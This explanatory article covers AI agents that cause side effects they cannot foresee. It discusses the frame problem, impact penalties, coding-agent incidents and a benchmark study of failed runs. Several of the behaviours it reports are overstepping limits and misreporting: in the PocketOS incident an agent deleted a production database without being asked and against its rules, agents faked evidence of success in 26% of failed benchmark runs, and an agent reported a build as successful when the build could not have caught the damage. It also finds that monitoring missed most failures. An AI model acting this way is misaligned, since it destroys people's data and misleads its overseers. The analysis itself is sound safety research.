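# Unknown side effects when AI agents act in domains absent from their training

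## What an agent has to know about its own actions

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions which change software or the physical world. It can complete its task and still cause damage, because it does not know how its actions affect objects, tools or systems that its design and training never covered. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) details an example researchers often use, in which a robot has to push a box from one location to another as quickly as possible. The robot's internal model includes everything that affects speed: where the robot and the box are, how a push moves the box, and how long each move takes. A rug lies on the fastest route. The designers overlooked what pushing a box does to a rug, so the robot pushes the box straight across and dirties the rug, yet performs perfectly on speed,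 the only measure it has.

### States, actions and the transition model

Most work on such agents describes the world as a series of states. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action takes the world from one state to the next. The transition model is whatever the agent uses, explicitly or not, to predict the next state from the current state and an action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the usual mathematical form, a function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Some agents compute these predictions before they act, while others act on learned habits that only implicitly reflect anything they have learned about consequences.

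A side effect is a change an action causes that is not part of the task. The research is mostly about *negative* side effects, the ones people don't want.

Suppose the true state of the room has $n$ features, $s = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$, but the agent represents only the first $k < n$ of them, $\tilde{s} = (f_1, \dots, f_k)$. In the rug example, the true state contains the robot's position, the box's position and the condition of the rug, while the agent's state contains only the two positions. Pushing the box across the rug changes all three features. The agent predicts the two positions correctly but cannot represent the change to the rug. Its predictions match everything it can observe afterwards, so it has no error to learn from.

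Telling such an agent about the rug may not help either. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, point out that an agent's state may include only the features its task needs, which can prevent it from learning to avoid the harm. If the owner moves the rug between runs and complains whenever it gets dirty, the same push from the same position can bring a complaint on Monday and none on Tuesday. The agent represents the two situations identically, so the complaints look random. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose having a person change the room instead, for example by rolling up the rug, so that the robot needs no new knowledge.

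Gaps that hurt the task itself are easier to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone controller that observes user demand but not its own battery level, and so cannot make good charging decisions. Someone will notice when the drone's battery runs out, but the rug robot's gap is easier to miss because the robot still delivers its box on time every day.

An agent may also represent the right feature and still get the effect wrong, for instance by tracking the rug's condition while predicting that boxes leave it clean. The obvious remedy is to learn a better transition model, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that accurate models are hard to learn in complex environments, that agents can exploit a model's errors with possibly catastrophic results, and that training minimises prediction error, which is a different goal from acting well. A model with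 a tiny average error can still be wrong about the one effect that matters. *EnvRL* (2026) addresses part of this problem by training agents to predict the next state and to infer which action connects two consecutive states. But the training examples come from the agents' own interactions, so the method can't teach them about objects they have never touched.

### Three causes that look alike from outside

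Three different failures can leave the rug dirty. Here, an agent's "knowledge" means only what its transition model contains or what the agent can correctly state.

**Missing knowledge** means that the transition model omits or misstates an effect of the action. The rug robot is one case, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, describes another. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped in front of seagulls that would not leave the road. The cars' rule against hitting obstacles was fine, but they lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles a bird into leaving, which the developers later added.

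**Unused knowledge** means that the agent can state an effect when asked but does not consider it when acting. A robot that runs on a language model might correctly answer that a muddy box will stain a rug, then plan the shortest route without considering the rug. People often do this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* notes that novice chess players miss consequences of their moves even though they have all the information they need to work them out.

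With a **false premise**, the agent knows what the action does in general but is wrong about the present situation. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a case from South Korea in which a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it.

The distinction matters because the repairs have little in common. An agent with missing knowledge needs new information about the world, one with unused knowledge needs something that makes it apply the information when it chooses an action, and one with a false premise needs to check the situation again. The damage alone often doesn't show which problem caused it. The same survey mentions a vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Its model may not have covered smearing, or its sensors may have registered ordinary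 dirt. If an agent can answer questions, an investigator can describe the true situation and ask what the action would do. If the agent cannot say, the knowledge was missing. If it can, the investigator can then check what the agent took the situation to be when it acted. A wrong description suggests a false premise, and a correct one suggests unused knowledge. Some cases will be mixed, and the question itself may influence the agent's answer.

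In a related but separate failure, an agent may foresee an effect without knowing that people mind it. The survey's example is a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable. Its transition model is complete, but it lacks information about people's preferences, which they can supply through feedback. Much research concerns how they can do this.

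The literature does not always separate effects an agent cannot represent from effects it can represent but does not know people mind. Saisubramanian and colleagues introduce the rug as something the agent's model leaves out, but in their experiments each state records the surface type under the robot. Pushing the box over one surface carries a penalty of 10, over another a penalty of 5, and the agent has to learn those penalties. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can learn what people mind, not whether it can discover an effect it cannot represent. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likewise defines negative side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" and then studies those that come from an incomplete reward function, which scores how well the agent is doing.

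The robot in the rug story lacks both a way to predict that its actions will dirty the rug and a penalty for dirtying it. It needs both, because with a perfect transition model and a reward only for speed it will dirty the rug even though it predicts the result, and a penalty won't prevent the damage if the robot can't predict it.

### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

The rug robot's mistake is an example of an old problem in AI. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem while trying to make programs reason about action in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If a program paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, it cannot conclude from these rules that the object is still blue, because they don't rule out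 that moving also changes colour. The programmer has to add that moving does not change colour and that painting does not change position. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this takes almost $M \times N$ extra statements about what actions do not change.

The solution is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Logicians took a couple of decades to make this precise, and the Encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as more or less solved. However, the default can cause an agent to miss side effects. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but a robot that updates only the obvious facts will still have the spoon recorded as being in the cupboard.

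Indirect effects of this kind make up the ramification problem, which *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus* describes as the frame problem for actions with indirect effects. Thielscher, in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*, credits the problem to Finger in 1987 and works through a small electric circuit in which a bulb is on exactly when its two switches are in the same position. If somebody flips one switch, the rule stays true only if the bulb changes or the other switch moves by itself, and the two repairs are equally good logically. Thielscher's program picks the right one because a person has given it a list of what can influence what, in which each switch affects the bulb but not the other switch. From that list and the rule, it derives eight causal relationships automatically. A program whose list had no entry for boxes and rugs would derive nothing about them.

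McCarthy's qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works as expected. His example in *Circumscription* is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. He proposed another default, which is to assume that the boat can be used unless the known facts imply that something prevents it. He rejected the suggestion that probabilities would solve the problem, because a possibility such as a sea monster never enters the set to which people assign probabilities, so they don't even judge it unlikely.

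These old problems roughly match the causes above. An agent that doesn't foresee a ramification is missing knowledge, and one that doesn't check a qualification has a false premise. Unused knowledge resembles a wider version of the frame problem that philosophers took up later. That problem is how an agent that knows a great many facts can tell which are relevant to what it is about to do. Few agents today reason in McCarthy's logic, but the default has survived, because an agent in effect treats any feature missing from its state as unchanged.

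### From wrong objectives to incomplete models

The modern discussion starts with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sorted accidents with machine learning systems by where the design went wrong. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase that is in its way. The paper classed side effects as a problem of wrong objectives, where the harm would persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". It put accidents from poor beliefs in a separate group, for designs whose objective would have been right if the system had known enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, likewise held that an objective that mentions only the box expresses indifference to everything else, including the vase.

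This account works well for an agent that can predict the broken vase, but it fits the Boston cars badly, since their objective was fine. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore shifted the emphasis to incomplete models. They gave three reasons why an agent may have no prior knowledge of its side effects: designers find such effects hard to identify in advance, the place of deployment may differ from the place of training and testing, and people's preferences vary and are hard to encode. The third reason again concerns a missing preference, not a gap in the transition model. They also classified negative side effects by seven properties.

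| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes pedestrians; a car misses a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Paint covers a mark on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirty rugs are a constant problem where rugs cover most of the floor |
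| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips while pushing a box scratches the wall 20% of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's sensors register the scratch, or miss it |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Seagulls stop the car; a dirty rug does not stop the box |

For an agent that doesn't know the side effects of its actions, observability is probably the most important property. An agent that can see the harm, or at least the conditions that trigger it, can link a correction to what it observes. Reversibility determines how much of the harm from a first mistake can be undone. A robot can learn that it marks walls by marking one, if someone is willing to repaint, but it can't restore a vase it breaks. Stochasticity affects how much an agent can learn from a good outcome. If a slip causes a scratch only one time in five, a robot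 that has slipped once without scratching anything has learned little about the risk.

### Why a penalty on change does not cure ignorance

If nobody can list every side effect to avoid in advance, an attractive alternative is to penalise the agent for changing things in general. Most versions subtract a penalty from the reward, giving $r - \beta \cdot d$, where $d$ measures how far the world differs from some baseline and $\beta$ weights the penalty.

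The best-known measure is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline and $R(s; x)$ is how reachable $x$ is from $s$, from 0 for never to 1 for certainly. The baseline they favour is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Other baselines cause unwanted behaviour. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in one of their test environments took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have been irreversible.

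Relative reachability works as intended when the agent represents the thing at risk. In one environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest path leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. An agent with no penalty took that path. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent pushed the box to the side, where it could still be moved, and scored close to the optimum.

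Suppose the rug example has 100 possible arrangements of robot and box, the robot can always get from any one to any other, and nobody cleans the rug. If we include the rug's condition, there are 200 states, 100 with a clean rug and 100 with a dirty one. The robot can reach all 200 before the push but only the 100 dirty ones afterwards, so $d$ is 100/200, or 0.5, and with a sensible $\beta$ the robot goes around the rug. But the robot's features do not include the rug. They distinguish only 100 states, and the robot can reach all of them both before and after the push, so the penalty is zero for any value of $\beta$. A variant that discounts distant states would add a small penalty for moves that take time to undo, but that penalty would be the same over rug and bare floor.

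This blind spot follows from the definition, and the tests by Krakovna and colleagues were not designed to expose it. Their gridworlds included the box, the vase and the sushi in the state, and a perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of doing nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues wanted to use relative reachability for comparison, but they judged a direct comparison infeasible because the method's assumptions fail when the agent has no prior knowledge of its side effects. They had to give it a model of those effects learned by querying an oracle. Newer variants have the same limit. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) bases its penalty on the difference between the outcomes an agent imagines from acting and from doing nothing, so the penalty misses any harm that those imagined outcomes leave out.

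Such penalties could still plausibly limit changes the agent cannot see, wherever those changes go together with ones it can see. For example, a robot that moves less furniture may also scratch less floor. The two kinds of change don't go together in the rug example, because the box starts and ends in the same places on either route.

Giving the agent more features helps up to a point. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that predicting the consequences of an action is fundamental to minimising side effects, and they advise against limiting that ability. They also show that penalising every change fails in a world where small causes have large and scattered results. Every action there changes a great deal, so the agent either does nothing or runs with a penalty too weak to matter. Someone therefore has to choose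 which features count. Amodei and colleagues noted that whether a spinning fan counts as a constant or a constantly changing environment can depend on how it is represented. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an impact measure defined over the positions of atoms, which drops to zero once the AI concludes that there are no atoms, only quarks.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of its waste. It may well choose a reaction that yields a small amount of poison over one that yields a large amount of oxygen.

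### Unfamiliar situations and two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that lacks knowledge might at least notice that its situation is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data from which the model learned. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to clean offices and now works on a factory floor, where its habits may be dangerous. They were particularly worried about silent failure, in which the system carries on as confidently as before. The South Korean case of the vacuum cleaner and the woman asleep on the floor fits this description. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the trouble with hair came to light only after the product reached Asia.

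An unfamiliar situation is not necessarily dangerous. Most new rugs can be walked on without harm, while a robot can do damage in a room it has crossed many times if it is wrong about what is in the room today.

Uncertainty about what an action will do can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little knowledge, so more data can reduce it. For example, a robot that tracks the state of the floor but has never pushed a box across a rug could learn the effect from a few trials on an old rug. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the robot collects. If a slipping robot scratches the wall one time in five, it can estimate that rate accurately from a thousand recorded slips but still can't predict whether the next slip will leave a mark.

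Epistemic uncertainty is a reason for an agent to find out more before acting, by asking, looking something up or running a test. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, the agent can only decide whether the risk is worth taking or choose an action with better odds. Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends partly on what the agent represents. A robot with no moisture sensor has to treat its slips as chance, but they may become predictable once it can tell a wet floor from a dry one.

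Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty, for example from the disagreement among several separately trained models. McCarthy's remark about the sea monster applies to these estimates too. If an agent's model has no feature for the condition of the rug, it cannot represent uncertainty about whether the rug will get dirty, and ten such models would agree completely. A detector can still flag the rug if the robot has a camera and its training images contained only bare floors, because an image of a patterned rug is then out-of-distribution, even though nothing in the robot represents dirt. The flag doesn't indicate what will go wrong, but it can give the robot a reason to stop before the push.

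## Software agents that misjudged what a command would do

Coding agents are AI agents that write software and run commands on a computer. A language model chooses each tool call (a structured request to run a program or use an online service) and then reads the text that comes back. That text is most of the agent's information about the state of the computer. A command that prints nothing may have worked or failed, and a folder's name doesn't show whether its contents are stored elsewhere on the disk. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents lost or destroyed people's data because they misjudged what a command would do.

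### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename its working folder and move the files there into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. It moved the files, couldn't find them afterwards and reported its own "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

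Gupta's explanation depends on how the Windows command `move` treats its destination. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing by that name exists, `move` gives the file that name. Suppose an agent moves `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, one at a time, to a folder called `project` that doesn't exist. The first move renames `a.txt` to `project`. The second renames `b.txt` to `project`, replacing the first file, and the third does the same with `c.txt`. The agent expects a folder with three files, but only one file is left, named `project`, with the contents of `c.txt`.

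Programmers on the forum Hacker News doubted that this is what happened, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. The agent had used one command, `move *`, for all the files, and the commenters disagreed about what that does in Windows. One wrote that the command fails with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another wrote that it creates the missing folder and moves everything in. A third saw no sign in the agent's output of the file that would be left over if Gupta's account were right. Gupta had said that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. The commenters did not establish where the files went.

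The cause, a false premise, is easier to identify than the mechanism. In every version of events, the agent was wrong about the state of the folders, either when it acted or when it looked for the files. If the folder had existed, the move would have done what the agent expected.

Listing the parent folder after the command to create the new one would have shown whether the new folder existed. Ending the destination path with a backslash would have made the check automatic. When one commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it could not find the path and moved no files. The agent stated that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder, yet it was sending the files there. If it could not inspect the destination, it had good reason not to move someone's only copy of the files to it. Some commenters suspected that the same limits had stopped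 the agent from creating the new folder.

### PocketOS and the shared volume

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment where developers test changes away from real customers, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so one request deleted both in nine seconds.

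The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS fell back on a backup that was three months old, and its founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the missing data after two days, according to Computing, although Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the months since that backup as permanently lost.

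When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. If that answer is accurate, the main cause was a mistaken belief about what the volume contained. The agent gave no sign of thinking that the data on a volume would survive its deletion.

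With the backups, the agent may instead have lacked general knowledge about Railway, which stores backups on the volume they protect. Correcting one error would not have corrected the other. Even if the volume had belonged only to staging, the agent would have destroyed every backup of the staging data while perhaps assuming that someone could restore the data.

The agent could have discovered its mistake by looking up which environments used the volume, and it could have checked Railway's documentation to learn about the backups. Jacobs reports that the agent's access token had broad permissions and that Railway's interface let a single call wipe a volume without confirmation. If PocketOS had given the agent a token that worked only in staging, Railway would have rejected the call even if the agent had not discovered its mistake.

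Ignorance doesn't fully explain the deletion. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a volume, and its instructions prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Even if it had been right about the volume, it would have been deleting company property on its own initiative to get past a login problem.

### Claude Code and the Windows junctions

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a working project that analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project where the agent could test repairs without touching the live files.

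Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`, then `mirror\prices\2019.csv` and `live\prices\2019.csv` are the same file under two names, and deleting one deletes the other. The script followed the junctions and deleted the live files they led to.

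The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The developer identified the rest as live files. The deletion also reached the folder where Git, the version control system, keeps a project's history. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

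All of this comes from the developer's Reddit post, which TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says has since been deleted. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

The cause depends on what the agent knew when it wrote the script. If it didn't know that the mirror contained junctions, it acted on a false premise about this folder. If it knew about them but expected its script to stop at them, it didn't know what its deletion routine does to a junction. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent took the junctions for actual folders, which suggests a false premise. But one detail in Antipov's account suggests that the agent knew about the junctions. The script emptied the folders behind them but left the junctions in place, and a script that treated them as ordinary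 folders would probably have removed them too. A false premise still seems more likely, but checking the script could settle the question. If it contains a line that handles junctions, the agent knew they were there.

A dry run that counted the files to be deleted would have caught the error in either case, because the total would have been about seven and a half times the number of files in the mirror. Reading the list of paths might not have helped, because every path would have begun with the mirror's folder. Restricting the agent to the mirror would also have worked, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files its commands can reach, does not run on Windows without an added Linux layer.

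### Other ways for a command to go wrong

Newer models have continued to act on false premises of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August 2026 the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Two reports from user forums look different.

One, *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, concerns Google's coding tool Antigravity. The agent wanted to read each of a set of files, change the text and write it back, and it did so with a single line of Python:

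`open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`

Python works through this line from left to right. It first opens the file for writing, which empties it, and then opens it for reading, when nothing is left to read. About 54 source files lost their contents, and the Undo function did not restore them. The agent had reported a successful build, but the build ran before the command, so it could not have detected the damage. This is plausibly a case of unused knowledge. Python tutorials explain early on that opening a file with `"w"` empties it, and a language model that writes Python can very likely state this when asked. Nobody appears to have asked this model, so the classification is a guess.

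The other, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, comes from a Cursor user whose agent tried to delete one temporary folder. The command named the right folder, but the user believes a backslash before a quotation mark changed how the Windows command interpreter read the path. The deletion spread to the whole drive, and Windows logged about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The agent saw an error code and found that the temporary folder still existed, so it concluded that the clean-up had failed, although the error text listed folders from the top of the drive.

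If the diagnosis is right, the agent may have understood what deleting a folder does without knowing what the text it sent would do. Better knowledge of the delete command would not have helped, because the agent lacked knowledge of what happens to text between the model and the program. It could have caught the problem by having the interpreter print the path as it had parsed it before passing that path to a delete command.

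### What an agent's own explanation is worth

The PocketOS diagnosis depends heavily on the agent's own account of its reasoning, and such accounts are weak evidence. When someone asks a language model why it ran a command, it writes an answer from the transcript and the question. The transcript includes the commands, their output and any reasoning the model wrote at the time, but not the computation that selected the command. The model therefore has to produce a plausible explanation, much as an outside reader would.

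Commenters in the Hacker News thread disagreed about whether to ask a model why it did something. One said the model can only act out how a person might answer. Another replied that a model can read a long transcript much faster than a person can and find useful facts in it, such as whether it received the full output of a command. A third suggested writing a false transcript and asking the model why it did those things, and expected it to give reasons for actions it never took. These are users' impressions rather than experimental results, though anyone can try the test.

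The PocketOS agent's explanation mixed a claim that other people can check with one they can't. The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation, which a log of its tool calls would confirm or refute. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but no log can confirm a guess that the agent didn't write down beforehand. If it did make that guess, it acted on a false premise. But it may never have considered the deletion's scope and only supplied the guess later because it makes sense of the command. That would be closer to unused knowledge, since the agent could evidently name the risk when asked.

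A model's apology is also poor evidence of what it knew when it made the mistake. One commenter described asking models about functions the models had invented. The models replied that, on further review, the functions did not exist, and the commenter concluded that they had known this all along. But a model that tends to agree with users' complaints would give the same reply even if it had not known.

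A better test is to rerun the decision. An investigator could restore a copy of the system as it was before the deletion and run the agent twenty times from the same point, adding the sentence "production also uses this volume" in half the runs. If the agent deletes the volume only when the sentence is missing, the false belief mattered. If it deletes the volume either way, correcting the belief would not have prevented the loss. This test relies on what the agent does, not on whether it can describe itself accurately.

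### What went wrong in 1,184 failed runs

People report incidents because they are dramatic, so a handful of them can't show how common each cause is. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic count, based on coding agents running Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in an isolated environment. Automatic tests then check the final state to decide whether the run passes.

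The study combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three scaffolds, the software that connects a model to the command line. To compare the 21 combinations on the same tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 89 tasks for which they had runs from every combination. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. For each failure, they looked for the error that determined the outcome and assigned it a cause.

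| Group | Cause | Share of decisive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglects a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreads output | 4.4% |
| | Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap: lacks domain, tool or API knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Sound strategy, faulty execution | 8.8% |
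| Environment (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues call an error "epistemic" when the information that would have prevented it was already available and the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. This differs from the word's meaning in "epistemic uncertainty". They call it a "competence" error when the agent lacked the knowledge or ability that the task required. Whether an error counts as a false premise or a knowledge gap therefore depends on whether the agent could have found the answer in the information available to it.

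In one example, an agent that had to create a shared folder began its command with `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights. The system returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that the program isn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command was to create the folder without `sudo` and, if that worked, use `sudo` to add a group of users. The same message came back. The second half of such a command runs only if the first half succeeds, so the message was evidence that the folder now existed. The agent clearly knew how to create a folder, but it still believed that it had no permission, built everything in a different place and failed the task.

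In another run, an agent tried to enter the folder that held a project's Git repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output to mean it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the problem only when Git reported that there was no repository there, 17 steps after recovery had become impossible. One short command would have shown the agent which folder it was in. The run closely resembles the Gemini CLI case, in which a command also failed silently.

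Agents make these errors early, well before any sign of trouble appears. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. After that error, the median run had only one step in which it could still recover, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16. An agent working on real files could run several irreversible commands before that sign appeared.

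Monitoring by another model also missed most failures. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of each of 600 runs and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The monitor caught 15% of the runs that a false premise had made unrecoverable when it was given only the task's name, and 32% when it was also given the task's requirements. Across all causes, it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no return. A false premise is hard to spot from a transcript because every later step is consistent with it.

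Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but in 92% of the successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. The comparison is observational, and the signals in the failed runs may have been harder to interpret.

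The study also gives a reason to distrust agents' reports about their own work. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent used fabricated evidence to claim success. Most of this fabrication (84%) began when the run became unrecoverable or later.

### How often the cause is ignorance of effects

The Terminal-Bench figures suggest that false premises cause more failures than missing knowledge does, but they need some interpretation before they can be applied to side effects.

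The 24.0% of failures attributed to knowledge gaps includes any missing knowledge of a domain, a tool or an API. An agent that doesn't know the formula a task requires is counted here, even if it can predict the effect of every command it runs. If the labels are right, the share of failures in which the agent didn't know what its action would do must therefore be smaller than 24.0%, but the published categories don't show how much smaller.

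The labels also can't distinguish an agent that lacked knowledge from one that had it but didn't use it. The annotators read what each agent did but did not question the models afterwards about the commands. If an agent ran the faulty line of Python from the Antigravity case, an annotator could reasonably record a knowledge gap, although the same model might explain the fault correctly when asked. Zhao and colleagues report high agreement between annotators on root causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels before people reviewed them, and the reviewers may have agreed partly because they started from the same draft. Agreement on a label also doesn't show that the cause can be identified from a transcript.

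The biggest difficulty is that the benchmark counts unfinished tasks, not side effects, which are damage outside the task. Most of the 1,184 failures may have harmed nothing. For example, an agent that builds a website in the wrong folder wastes time but destroys no data. The tests check only what the task asked for, so the rug robot from the opening example would have passed such a test, and the 610 successes may include runs in which the agent changed things it should have left alone.

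*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that operational errors were the rarest symptom of trouble, at 2.87%. This doesn't contradict the 30.7% from Terminal-Bench, which describes causes within runs that had already failed rather than symptoms in everyday sessions. The lower figure suggests that cases like PocketOS are a small part of what goes wrong between developers and agents. But it offers limited reassurance, because a count of symptoms gives a call that deletes a company's database the same weight as a trivial error.

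In these data, not knowing what a command does in general is a substantial cause of failure but probably not the main one. A reasonable upper limit for its share is about a quarter of failed benchmark runs, and false premises account for somewhat more. The three large incidents fit the same pattern, and the clearest example of something the agent may not have known is the location of PocketOS's backups. Nobody can yet say what percentage of actual damage each cause accounts for. That would require a collection of harmful runs, including ones that passed their tests, in which investigators had also questioned the agents about the commands and replayed the decisions.

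## Household robots and hazards they recognise only when asked

In most of the coding incidents, it was hard to tell whether the model didn't know what its command would do or knew but didn't use that knowledge, because nobody had asked it beforehand. In 2026 several research groups tested this distinction with household robots. They showed a model a scene and an instruction and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be dangerous. Separately, they had the same model control a robot with the same instruction.

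### Two ways for a large model to drive a robot

A VLM agent is a general vision-language model, trained on text and images, that controls a robot by calling motion commands. The model receives an instruction and camera images and replies with a command, such as one to pick up whatever is at a certain point in the image. After the robot moves, the model receives new images. It usually has no training on the task or the robot, but it has learned a great deal about kitchens, knives and medicine from the web. Its developers have also trained it to refuse harmful requests. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* that this refusal training takes place almost entirely in chat and virtual environments.

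This approach now rivals purpose-built robot models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first of 43 entries on RoboDojo-Sim, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in 22% of episodes, against 19% for the runner-up, which was built for robots.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also starts as a vision-language model. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, until it turns images and an instruction directly into arm movements. *Actions as Language* (2025) warns that this can overwrite general knowledge from earlier training. Some developers mix the two kinds of data. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the influential early model RT-2 learned from web and robot data together. But the robot recordings show robots completing tasks, so they contain no examples of a robot declining one.

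### The same instruction as a question and as a task

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on LBJ-Bench, which has 91 hazardous and 12 safe scenes on a simulated kitchen table. They took the hazards from housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys, and sorted them into fire, contact with heat, collisions and falls, electricity, poisoning and property damage. In one scene, a cat sits in the path of a microwave door that the robot is told to close. The robot can't complete any of the hazardous tasks safely, so it should decline them all. The safe scenes call for similar movements with nothing at risk, to show whether a model can do such tasks at all.

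A program checks the simulator's state after every step to decide whether harm has occurred. When three people watched 100 recorded episodes, their majority verdict matched the program's on 98. The simulator does not model heat, fire or breakage, so "harm" means that the robot has created a dangerous situation, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

Twelve VLM agents faced each hazardous scene in three wordings, for a total of 273 instructions per model. When acting, they could reply with a "refuse" command. When asked about safety, they saw the same image and instruction and answered yes or no to whether carrying it out would pose a risk. The three wordings disguised the request or gave a reason for it, but together they led to harm about as often as plain wording did (37.4% of episodes, compared with 37.5%).

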